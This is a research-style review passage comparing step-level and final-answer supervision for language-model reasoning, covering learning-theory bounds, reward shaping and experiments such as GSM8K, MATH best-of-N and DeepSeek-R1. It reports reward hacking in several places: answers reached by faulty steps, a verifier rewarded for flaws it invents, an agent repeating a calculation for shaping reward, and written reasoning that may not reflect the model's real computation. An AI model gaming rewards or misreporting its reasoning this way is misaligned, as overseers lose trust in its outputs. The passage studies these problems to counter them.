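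Let T be 1,000, with all prompt lengths equally likely. After 99 examples without steps, the learner knows at most 99 of the 1,000 answers and has to guess the others, so its average error rate is at least 45 per cent. With steps, a single example whose prompt has i zeros reveals bits i + 1 to i + 1,000, which include the answers for all shorter prompts. The learner then fails only on prompts longer than any it has seen. The chance that a new prompt is longer than all 99 earlier ones is at most 1 in 100, and the same bound would hold if T were a million.

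Hanneke and colleagues proved that, without step labels, almost any growth rate between constant and linear occurs for some class. The rate r(T) need only be non-decreasing and satisfy r(T₁ + T₂) ≤ r(T₁) + r(T₂). They obtained the slower rates by restricting where ones may appear in the hidden sequence. If ones can appear only at positions 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, or at a shifted copy of that pattern, the VC dimension of the answer task grows as the square root of T, so a hundred steps multiply it by 10 instead of 100.

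These results describe the worst class of each type. Joshi and colleagues also showed that for a finite class, a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of its size is enough with or without step labels, whatever T is. A real network stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so its class is finite. But for a network with billions of weights, that number is in the billions, so the result gives little assurance to a developer with a few thousand problems.

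The constant in the theorem of Hanneke and colleagues could still be exponentially larger than the VC dimension. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removed this excess. It shows that when the vocabulary has only two tokens, learning to produce a whole chain of steps takes at most a constant factor more examples than the formula above gives for a single token. Li's learner is far too slow to run because it builds and processes an enormous graph for every new prompt.

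*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) gives a practical method that trains several models on random resamples of the data and chooses each token by majority vote. For T = 1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, 18 models are enough. A single model that fits all the training steps can need a number of examples that grows with log T, because it has to be right at every step. The vote only requires most of the models to be right at each step, and different models may fail at different steps.

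### Why this is not standard classification

In standard classification, a learner trains on labeled inputs and then predicts the same kind of label for new inputs. Learning from answers alone fits this description, but Hanneke and colleagues point out that learning from steps does not if only the final answer counts at test time. The training examples then contain information that is missing from the test, so the usual VC formula does not apply directly.

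If the learner is tested on the steps as well as the answer, the whole chain of T tokens becomes one long label, and Li proves that the task is then ordinary classification with many possible labels. Most of the proofs above use this approach, because a learner that gets the whole chain right must also get the answer right.

But learning the final answer can be much easier than learning the whole chain. Hanneke and colleagues constructed a class with infinite VC dimension for which, whenever T is even, the learner needs no examples to predict the final answer, yet no number of examples would let it learn the whole chain. An upper bound on the examples needed to learn the chain also holds for the answer, but it may therefore be far too high. When only the answer matters, steps are useful only insofar as they help to identify a rule that answers correctly.

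### How much a step tells the learner

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, proposed a measure of this value. Consider every rule in the class whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. For each of these bad rules, find the probability that its steps and answer both match the correct ones on a random input, so that the example fails to expose it. If q is the largest of these probabilities, the CoT information is

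I = −ln q.

A bad rule survives m independent examples with probability at most qᵐ, which equals e^(−mI). Adding up this risk over all the rules in a finite class H gives a sufficient number of examples,

m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / I.

Suppose the class has 1,000 rules, and the learner needs at most 1 per cent error with 99 per cent confidence. If every step merely copies the prompt, all rules produce the same steps, so the steps don't help the learner. The bad rule that is hardest to detect may then match the correct one on almost 99 per cent of inputs, so I is about 0.01 and the formula gives roughly 1,150 examples, as many as without steps. If instead every bad rule produces a visible difference in its steps or answer on at least half of the inputs, I is at least 0.69 and 17 examples are enough. If the steps state the rule itself, for example by listing positions 2, 3, 5 and 8 in the parity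 task, I is infinite and one example is enough.

For running parities, step labels do not lower the statistical bound on the number of examples, although the same kind of label turns an exponential computational guarantee into a polynomial one. The hardest rival to rule out is a set such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which differs from the correct one only in the last position. Its two step labels always match the correct ones, and its answer matches half of the time, so q is 1/2 with or without step labels. The formula gives 13 examples in both cases for 99 per cent confidence, even though the labels rule out many other rivals sooner.

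In other tasks the statistical gain is large. Altabaa and colleagues simulated finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a fixed set of states, and then accept or reject the string. The steps were the states the machine visited. Based on the CoT information, they predicted that for strings of ten symbols a step-labelled example would be worth about 600 answer-only examples, and the gains in simulation ranged from 100-fold to 1,000-fold. Most of the benefit came from the early states. For a version of the threshold rules with 16 steps, the predicted gain was only about sixfold, and the simulated gain was about fivefold. Correct step labels can therefore differ greatly in how much information they give a learner.

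### When the steps do not fit the learner

If the three assumptions hold, I is never smaller than ε, so step labels cannot worsen the guarantee. Step labels can hurt when no rule in the class can produce the labelled steps. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which some rule gets every answer right, but every rule gets some step wrong on every input. If a learner picks the rule that makes a mistake, in the steps or the answer, on the fewest examples, all the rules tie, and it may choose one whose answers are mostly wrong. It would do better to fit only the answers.

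The theorems of Hanneke and colleagues also allow only one correct output per prompt, which they consider natural for yes/no questions. They note that tasks such as proving theorems would require a loss that accepts more than one correct output.

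## Proofs about step rewards and final rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own steps instead of copying correct ones, and receives either a reward for each step or a single reward at the end. Proofs for this setting concern how many attempts a learner needs under each kind of reward. Learning from final rewards sometimes takes only a few times as many attempts as learning from step rewards, and sometimes exponentially more. The difference depends largely on which situations the learner's data covers.

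### Learning from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared the two kinds of reward in offline learning, where the learner has a fixed collection of past attempts and cannot make new ones. An attempt, or trajectory, is a sequence of H states s with an action a in each. Under process supervision, the record of an attempt is

(s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …, s_H, a_H, r_H),

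where r₁ is the reward for the first step, and so on. Under outcome supervision it is

(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H, R), with R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H.

Under outcome supervision, the learner receives only the total of the step rewards. A task with only a final check also fits this format, because every reward before the last can be zero.

An older policy, π_off, produced the recorded attempts, and the learner wants to know how well a new policy π would do. Two coefficients measure how well the old attempts cover the new policy:

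- C_traj is the largest ratio, over all whole trajectories, of the trajectory's probability under π to its probability under π_off.
- C_sa is the largest ratio, over all steps and all pairs of a state and an action, of the pair's probability under π to its probability under π_off.

One example is a game with 20 rounds and two buttons in each round, where the state is just the round number. The old policy presses buttons at random, and the new one always presses left. Random pressing produces 20 lefts once in 2²⁰ attempts on average, so C_traj is 1,048,576. But it presses left in any given round half the time, so C_sa is only 2.

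With step rewards, a small C_sa is enough, because the learner can estimate the reward for each button separately. Totals seem to demand a small C_traj, since the learner can only check its estimates against whole trajectories. Jia and colleagues proved that a small C_sa is enough here too. Their learner considers N candidate reward functions, including the true one, and picks the function r̂ whose totals fit the recorded totals with the least squared error. If totals lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

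|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C_sa · log(N/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of recorded attempts, J(π) is the policy's true average total, and J_r̂(π) is its average total according to r̂. The learner can therefore fit r̂ on half of the data, fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and run any offline algorithm designed for step rewards. This method requires data with good coverage of every policy the algorithm might choose, but a more cautious version, which evaluates each policy under the least favorable model consistent with the data, requires good coverage of only the best policy.

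### Why cancelling errors cannot hide

The danger is a fitted function that is badly wrong about individual steps, with errors that cancel on the old policy's trajectories but not on the new policy's. The proof excludes this with a "change of trajectory measure" lemma. If f is the error of r̂ on a step and f(τ) is the sum of the errors on trajectory τ, then

average of f(τ)² under π ≤ constant × H³ × C_sa × average of f(τ)² under π_off,

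up to logarithmic factors.

Suppose two routes, A and B, lead into a state, and two routes, C and D, lead out of it. The fitted function is 0.3 too high on A and D, and 0.3 too low on B and C. The errors cancel on the trajectories AC and BD, but add up to +0.6 on AD and −0.6 on BC. The old policy chooses between C and D based only on the current state, so if it uses all four routes, it also produces all four combinations, and the errors on AD and BC show up in the recorded totals.

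The general proof extends this reasoning to every step:

1. Take a state s that the old policy visits often. Given s, the error accumulated before it is independent of the error accumulated after it. If either varied much, the total would vary too, and r̂ would fit the data badly. The error before s must therefore be close to some constant c(s), and the error after it close to −c(s).
2. States where this fails are rare under the old policy. The new policy visits them at most C_sa times as often.
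3. On a trajectory that avoids those states, the error on a step from s to s′ is close to c(s′) − c(s). Adding these differences cancels every intermediate c, so the total error is small even if the data never contained this combination of steps.

The fitted function may still give the wrong reward for every step. If it is 0.3 too high on A and B and 0.3 too low on C and D, all four totals are right. Such errors do not affect the comparison of policies, but they mean the theorem does not guarantee recovery of the true step rewards.

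The constant in the lemma's proof is 7,425, so the bound shows how the number of attempts grows but isn't useful for planning data collection. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives the exact growth rate, up to logarithmic factors. When each step reward lies between 0 and 1, a learner that sees only total rewards can get within ε of the best policy using on the order of H⁴C_sa/ε² attempts. Some tasks with just two actions and no randomness in the transitions require on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts. This is one factor of H more than with step rewards, a real but moderate increase for a task of 20 steps.

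### When the state is the whole text

C_sa can be much smaller than C_traj only if many trajectories pass through the same states. A language model that writes one token at a time normally has no shared states, because its state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. Two solutions that reach "6 masks a day" in different words are in different states, and all their later states differ too. The last state contains the whole trajectory, so C_sa essentially becomes C_traj. In the button game, C_sa would rise from 2 to 1,048,576 if the state recorded all earlier presses. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they discuss training on preferences between pairs of texts, and they point to robotics as an area where their tighter bounds could apply.

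The known guarantees for step rewards also depend on C_sa, so they weaken in the same way. The theorem therefore doesn't show that step rewards are better for language models, but it gives little assurance that final rewards are almost as good.

The theorem also assumes that the outcome is a sum of step rewards. This matters for reasoning tasks because a proof is correct only if all its steps are. Suppose that one button is right in each of the 20 rounds, and the outcome is 1 only if all 20 presses are right. Random pressing succeeds about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt gets 0, which reveals only that at least one press was wrong. If the outcome were instead the number of right presses, 20 attempts would usually give enough equations to solve for all the right buttons. With step rewards, a single attempt would reveal them.

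Ren and Xie proved that for such all-or-nothing outcomes, any offline learner may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even when C_sa is small and the transitions are deterministic. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, which applies when the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, because here it is their product. Adding to the state a record of whether every earlier press was right would turn the outcome back into a sum, but C_sa would again be about a million, because random data would almost never contain a perfect record in round 20.

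The exponential data requirement is severe only when successes are rare in the data. *The Critical Horizon* calculates that a model with an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each step right completes 100 steps without a mistake in about 37 per cent of attempts. For this model, successes are common enough to learn from.

### A two-step problem with an exponential gap

In online learning, the learner has to find good actions through its own attempts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem in which this search is easy with step rewards and practically impossible with final rewards.

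The learner has a list of arrows pointing in different directions in a space of d dimensions, and one of them is secretly the target. It picks an arrow, and the reward depends on the similarity x between that arrow and the target. The similarity is 1 for the target itself and at most 2/3 for any other arrow. A second step follows automatically, and the average rewards are

first step: [1 + x + relu(x − 2/3)] / 3, second step: (1 − x) / 3.

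| Similarity x | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 1 (the target) | 7/9 | 0 | 7/9 |

The similarity raises the first reward and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels in the total. With step rewards, every attempt gives a noisy measurement of x, and known methods can combine these measurements to find a good arrow after on the order of d²/ε² attempts. With only the total reward, all the wrong arrows look the same, so the learner has to try them one by one. The number of arrows can grow exponentially with d, and for d = 100 the construction allows about 640 million arrows.

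The offline theorem is compatible with this result because it assumes that the data already covers the relevant policies. If C_sa is small for the policy that picks the target, the old policy must have picked the target in a fair share of its attempts, so the search was already done by the time the data was collected. If the old policy had tried 640 million arrows equally often, C_sa would be 640 million, and the offline guarantee would require at least that many attempts.

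Chen and colleagues also proved a positive result for online learning, using the "coverability" C_cov, the smallest coverage coefficient that any single distribution of data could achieve against all policies at once. With final rewards, their algorithm needs on the order of C_cov·H³/ε² attempts, multiplied by a term for the complexity of the functions it considers. That is only about H times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards. In the arrow problem, however, C_cov equals the number of arrows. Step rewards help so much there because x has a simple linear structure, which lets the learner learn about arrows it has never tried.

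The offline method of fitting step rewards first and then choosing a policy can also fail online. In another example from Chen and colleagues, the true reward is 0.20 for the first step, then 0.20 for action a or 0.19 for action b. An alternative reward function assigns 0 to the first step, then 0.38 to a or 0.39 to b. Both functions give a total of 0.39 for b, so a learner that has tried only b may adopt the alternative, which wrongly predicts that a is worse. It then never tries a, so further attempts don't correct the mistake. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues avoids this problem by fitting rewards and future values together, favoring combinations that predict a high total.

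### How the signal weakens with length

*The Critical Horizon* examines how well a learner can detect the effect of an early step in the final result. Suppose a partial solution is either sound or unsound, and each later step has a 5 per cent chance of changing one into the other, through a slip or a lucky correction. An early mistake lowers the chance that the final solution is sound, but each later step reduces this effect by 10 per cent. After 20 steps, about 12 per cent of the effect is left.

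The number of results needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size. The general bound, for steps whose signal has already become weak, is

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) · Δ²).

Here H − t is the number of steps between step t and the result, Δ² measures how different the possible states are right after step t, and ε is the allowed error rate. η is the share of this difference that remains after each step, and in the example it is 0.9² = 0.81. If η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million results are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. If η = 0.7, the limit is only 32 steps. Doubling the number of results at η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps.

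A label in the middle of a solution reduces the number of steps the signal has to pass through. With η = 0.9 and a million results, a 500-step solution would need at least four evenly spaced checkpoints. According to the paper, this setting falls outside the offline theorem of Jia and colleagues because the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with length.

The bound applies only to methods that compare results. A learner that can tell sound intermediate states from unsound ones could calculate the effect of an early step with far fewer attempts. It would do this by estimating how often a step changes one kind of state into the other and how the last state affects the result. But recognising a sound state is the kind of judgement that a step label would supply, so this method may not be available in practice without step labels.

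The signal about an early mistake may be weak because later steps usually undo the mistake's effect, leaving it little influence on the final reward under the current policy. Missing the mistake then does little harm if the goal is only to get good results, but it matters more if the developer wants each step to be valid.

### Turning final rewards into step rewards

A learner can calculate a reward for each step without any step labels. Let V(s) be the average final reward when a fixed policy μ continues from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the same average when the next action is a. The advantage of the action is

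A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

When a model writes text, transitions are deterministic, because the next state is simply the old text plus the new step. If the only reward is R at the end, then Q for a step equals V for the text that includes it. Each advantage before the last is therefore V(s_{h+1}) − V(s_h), and the last is R − V(s_H). Their sum is

[V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + [V(s₃) − V(s₂)] + … + [R − V(s_H)] = R − V(s₁).

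Suppose a model answers the mask problem correctly half of the time, so V(s₁) = 0.5. The table shows invented values for two attempts that both begin with 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. One is the flawed solution with the line "there are 2 days in a day", and the other adds 6 and 2 instead of multiplying them.

| Step | Value after it, flawed solution | Advantage | Value after it, wrong answer | Advantage |
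|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 masks a day | 0.90 | +0.40 | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| Next calculation | 0.95 (6 × 2 = 12) | +0.05 | 0.10 (6 + 2 = 8) | −0.80 |
| Final answer | 1 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Sum | | +0.50 | | −0.50 |

In the wrong attempt, most of the negative advantage falls on the faulty addition, although nobody has marked the steps. In the flawed solution, the absurd line gets a small positive reward because it usually leads to 12.

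A common way to estimate V is to let the model finish the solution many times from each point and record how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues cite several methods from 2024 that use such continuations to train process reward models. Measuring small advantages this way requires many continuations. For example, estimating the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 with a standard error of 0.025 takes about 220 from each of the two points. *The Critical Horizon* states that if the results of continuations have a correlation of 0.2, 500 of them give about as much information as five independent ones. This limit doesn't apply when a fixed model samples each continuation independently from the same text.

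Other methods derive step scores from judgements of complete attempts without sampling continuations from every step. One group of reward models scores a whole solution by the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under a trained model and its probability under a reference model. Training adjusts these scores to fit preferences or other judgements of whole solutions. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum of scores, one per token. A token with probability 0.6 under the trained model and 0.3 under the reference model scores ln 2, or about 0.69. For deterministic tasks, Chen and colleagues fit a value function so that the step rewards it implies add up to the observed outcome. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) rewards states that came before successes in past attempts and penalises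 states that came before failures.

### Why advantages are safer rewards than Q-values

Jia and colleagues proved that, for any fixed policy μ, a policy that maximises the sum of the advantages defined by μ also maximises the original reward. The advantages that a policy π collects add up to J(π) − J(μ) on average, even when transitions are random. Since J(μ) does not depend on π, subtracting it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

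Using Q-values as step rewards can change which policy is best, though they seem an equally natural choice and some methods use them. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, the learner first chooses between states b and c and receives no reward for that choice. In b, the best action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. In c, the best action gives 2/3 and the other gives 1/2. The policy μ chooses b, but would take the worse action in either state.

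| Path, ending with the best action | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

The Q-value of going to c already includes the reward of 1/2 that μ would later get there. The next Q-value counts the reward in c again, so the sum is too high, and a policy trained on it loses 1/3. Advantages avoid this double counting because each one subtracts the reward μ was already expected to get.

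The guarantee requires training to maximise the sum of advantages over the whole attempt. A learner that maximised only the next advantage would also go to c, since 1/2 is more than 0. Errors in the estimated advantages can also add up. If they are typically e, the theorem limits the loss to 2H√C·e, where H is the number of steps and C is a coverage coefficient over all policies. With H = 20, C = 2 and e = 0.01, this limit is 0.57, more than half the range when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

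### Reward shaping

Researchers had studied extra rewards for intermediate progress, known as reward shaping, long before language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of shaping never changes which policies are best. It uses a potential Φ, which can be any function of the state, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

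If γ = 1 and Φ is zero at the end of an attempt, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₁), which is the same for all attempts from the same start. Setting Φ = V gives the advantages in the mask example. The errors c(s′) − c(s) remaining in the offline proof also have this form, which is why they are harmless.

Potential-based step rewards preserve the best policy even when the potential, Φ, is inaccurate. If Φ were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 at the three points before the final answer in the flawed solution, the step rewards would be −0.3, +0.5 and +0.3. They would still add up to 0.5, but they would be a poor guide to the quality of the steps. So the fact that step rewards preserve the best policy is not evidence that they are informative or speed up learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the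 same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values are based on the potential.

Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that is not a difference of potentials may change the best policy. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to this cause. Suppose the agent with the calculator gets 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for each correct calculation. Two calculations and an answer earn 1.2, but repeating 3 × 2 twenty times earns 2. With a potential based on V, the agent would earn a reward for the first calculation and almost nothing for repeating it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later characterised the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

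The guarantee has conditions that training systems do not always meet. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the potential must be zero in every final state when attempts have a finite length. Otherwise a wrong answer that looked promising could keep its high potential as a bonus. The paper also cites a 2012 proof that the potential may change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. Both statements can be true. If the potential stays fixed within each attempt, the additions still cancel and the best policy is the same, but a learner that stores estimates from earlier attempts has to work with changing rewards.

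*TACO* (2026) trains models to use tools and takes as its potential whether a trial answer at a given point is correct. The extra reward is the change in correctness from before a tool call to after it. The paper treats the shaping theorem as support for the form of this reward but does not claim an exact guarantee, because its training method normalises rewards across groups of attempts. *SHAPE* (2026) deliberately gives up the guarantee to discourage long-winded reasoning. It uses a smaller γ for longer segments. If γ is 0.95 and the potential stays at 0.9, the segment's shaping reward is −0.045, but at a potential of 0.1 it is only −0.005. The penalty is therefore small when the model explores with little prospect of success, and larger when it pads a nearly finished solution.

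### Information that the outcome does not contain

Rewards derived from outcomes spread the information in the outcome labels over the steps. Sampling more continuations adds more labels, but each still records only whether an attempt succeeded. In the arrow problem, almost every arrow has the same average total, so almost every advantage is close to zero and the learner gets no closer to the target. The original step rewards make the problem easy because they depend on x, which the total does not reveal.

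An independent judgement can add information in the same way. A person who rejects "there are 2 days in a day" uses knowledge that the answer key does not contain. In formal mathematics, the proof checker Lean can locate an error in a failed proof, whereas the final reward is 0 wherever the error occurs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal potential that rises along the correct part of a proof and collapses at the first error. The paper uses this potential as a model for step rewards but claims no guarantee, because nobody knows the true values.

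The effect of a judgement also depends on how it enters the reward. If a judge's opinion of each partial solution serves as the potential, it can guide the search, and even a mistaken opinion leaves the best policy unchanged. But such a reward cannot make the policy favour sound reasoning over unsound reasoning that is equally likely to reach the right answer, whereas a direct penalty can. With a 0.2 penalty for the absurd line, the flawed solution earns 0.8 and a sound one earns 1, although both reach the right answer. A mistaken penalty can also make a worse policy earn the highest reward.

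## Experiments comparing step feedback with answer feedback on written reasoning

Experiments with language models compare the two kinds of feedback by how often the final answer is right, how often the written steps are valid, and how much the labels cost. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the first large comparison, answer feedback and step feedback produced almost the same number of right answers, but the reasoning behind those answers differed.

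### Similar answers, different reasoning errors

Uesato and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model on 7,118 GSM8K problems and tested them on 1,319 others. They trained the process-based version to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions. The outcome-based version was given only five such solutions, as examples in its prompt. It generated 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it to imitate those that reached the right answer, then repeated these steps for several rounds. At test time, every system generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

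Finding faulty reasoning required human raters. For each of ten systems, the researchers took 200 problems that the system had answered correctly and asked raters to find the first major mistake, if any, in each solution. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect, or one that the model would have to undo to reach a correct solution. Raters could consult the dataset's own solution. The step error rate is the share of these correct-answer solutions with at least one major mistake. It leaves out solutions with wrong answers because software can already detect those.

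| How the solution writer learned | How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answers (%) | Step errors behind right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| From human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| From final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| From human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| From human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
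| From an outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |

With majority voting, the two versions gave wrong answers almost equally often. However, on about 15 per cent of all test problems, the outcome-based version reached the right answer with faulty steps, compared with 9 per cent for the process-based version. The raters often disagreed about what was a mistake. Counting only mistakes that both raters found lowers the step error rate from 19.8 to 7.9 per cent for the outcome-based version and from 11.4 to 4.8 per cent for the process-based version. Counting mistakes that either rater found raises the rates to 31.7 and 18.0 per cent. The outcome-based version has the higher error rate either way, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

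Step errors also fell when the solution writer learned from a reward model trained only on outcome labels. The writer imitated the solution that the reward model scored highest, instead of every solution with a right answer, and its step error rate dropped from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. The reward model seems to have learned to check steps, since its predictions agreed with human step labels 85 per cent of the time but agreed with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warned that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

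These comparisons used the same base model and the same problems but differed in labels and computation. Imitation required thousands of complete human solutions, while learning from final answers required the model to generate and filter many solutions. The process reward model started from the weights of the outcome reward model before training on step labels for 1,560 solutions, so its results reflect both kinds of label. If only final answers matter, the outcome labels were much more efficient, because they required a few tokens per problem instead of a few hundred.

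A low step error rate means only that few of the written steps are wrong. As Uesato and colleagues cautioned, most of a model's reasoning may happen in its activations, so it could write a flawless solution after reaching the answer in a different way. The same limit applies to every measurement of step validity in the later experiments.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Lightman and colleagues reported a clear advantage for process supervision in final accuracy, but they tested only how well the reward models they trained could select a correct solution from many, a method called best-of-N. The version of GPT-4 that generated the solutions stayed fixed throughout. It generated 1,860 solutions for each of 500 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. For each problem, software checked the final answer of the solution that the reward model scored highest.

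The process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.99 give a score of 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.30, the score falls to 0.27. Choosing the solution with the highest score gave the correct answer to 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for the outcome reward model and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote without a reward model.

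People supplied about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, working through each solution until the first incorrect step. Because this labeling was expensive, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but that the current process reward model rated highly. In separate tests with smaller models, choosing solutions this way made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. The outcome reward model trained on roughly ten times as many solutions, sampled without such selection, which software could label by checking the final answers. The difference of 5.8 percentage points is therefore between the best reward models the team could build with each kind of supervision, and these were trained on different sets of solutions.

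A second experiment held the data equal. The researchers used their large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions. Only the labels differed. One set of reward models received step labels, and the other two received a single label per solution, which came from one of two sources:

- **The answer check.** A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the key, so faulty reasoning with a lucky answer gets a positive label.
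- **The large reward model.** A solution gets one overall verdict from a model that has learned to judge steps, so many lucky answers get a negative label.

Step labels beat both versions of outcome supervision at every size of training set. Outcome labels from the large reward model also worked noticeably better than those from the answer check. Part of step labels' advantage over the answer check therefore comes from catching lucky answers, and the rest from showing where a solution goes wrong. Lightman and colleagues considered the large reward model's labels the more relevant baseline, because they thought MATH exaggerates the problem of lucky answers. However, this baseline doesn't avoid the cost of human step labels, because the large reward model learned from hundreds of thousands of them.

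Lightman and colleagues attributed their disagreement with the GSM8K study mainly to the number of step labels. In their data, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which would explain the similar results on GSM8K. They described their result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the method they considered safer also performed better. They measured performance only by whether the selected solutions had correct final answers, and didn't report how often the steps were valid.

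A reward model that succeeds at selecting solutions may still be unsuitable for training the model that writes them. During selection, that model is fixed, so the reward model's weaknesses do not affect what it writes, but if it is trained on the scores, it may learn to write steps that score well for the wrong reasons.

### DeepSeek's return to final answers

The most influential result of the following years came from training on answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The simpler one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning without first imitating any worked solutions. It was rewarded for reaching a correct result and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The content of the reasoning affected the reward only through the result.

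The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is also the basis of most of the later experiments. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt i with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If the attempt with "there are 2 days in a day" ends in the right answer, training makes that line more likely too.

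During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The model began to write longer solutions, check its work and try alternative approaches, although the reward did not require this. Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a purer test of outcome supervision than DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model, which first learned from thousands of readable examples. DeepSeek-R1 also received a reward for keeping its reasoning in one language, which slightly reduced its performance.

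Guo and colleagues had also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the procedure. They granted that process reward models are good at ranking finished solutions, which fits the best-of-N results, but found the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation.

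The objection about reward hacking applies to learned outcome reward models as well as process ones. For reasoning tasks, the team used neither and relied on rules such as comparing an answer with the key or running a program's tests. The other two objections are specific to steps and become stronger as reasoning gets longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero often wrote "wait" and revised what it had just written. A rule that marks everything after the first mistake as incorrect, like the one in the GSM8K study, would penalise a solution that corrects its own mistake. The team gives no figures for the abandoned attempts and warns that they do not prove that process reward models cannot produce good reasoners.

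*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar failure in more detail. The researchers divided reasoning into steps by sentences, line breaks or explicit tags. They scored the steps using a language model judge, rules that compared intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these designs gave a useful training signal for any of the three model sizes on either dataset. Even the plausible designs were specific to one type of task, so a reward that suited linear algebra differed substantially from one that suited logical inference.

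### Grading whole proofs for rigour

DeepSeek researchers Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) later argued in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept invalid proofs as correct. Many theorems also have no numerical answer to check. The researchers therefore trained one model to grade proofs and used its grades to train another to write them.

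Mathematical experts gave model-written proofs a score of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The grading model, called the verifier, had to list the problems it found in a proof and then give a score s′. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the experts' score.

Under this reward, the verifier can earn full marks on a flawed proof by giving the right score while listing flaws that do not exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the quality of the verifier's analyses, trained another model to predict these grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted grade. The average predicted grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained equally accurate. The predicted grades came from the same model used in the reward, so they are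 not an independent measurement of quality.

The proof writer had to produce a proof and an assessment of that proof. Its reward, if it followed the required format, was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its assessment).

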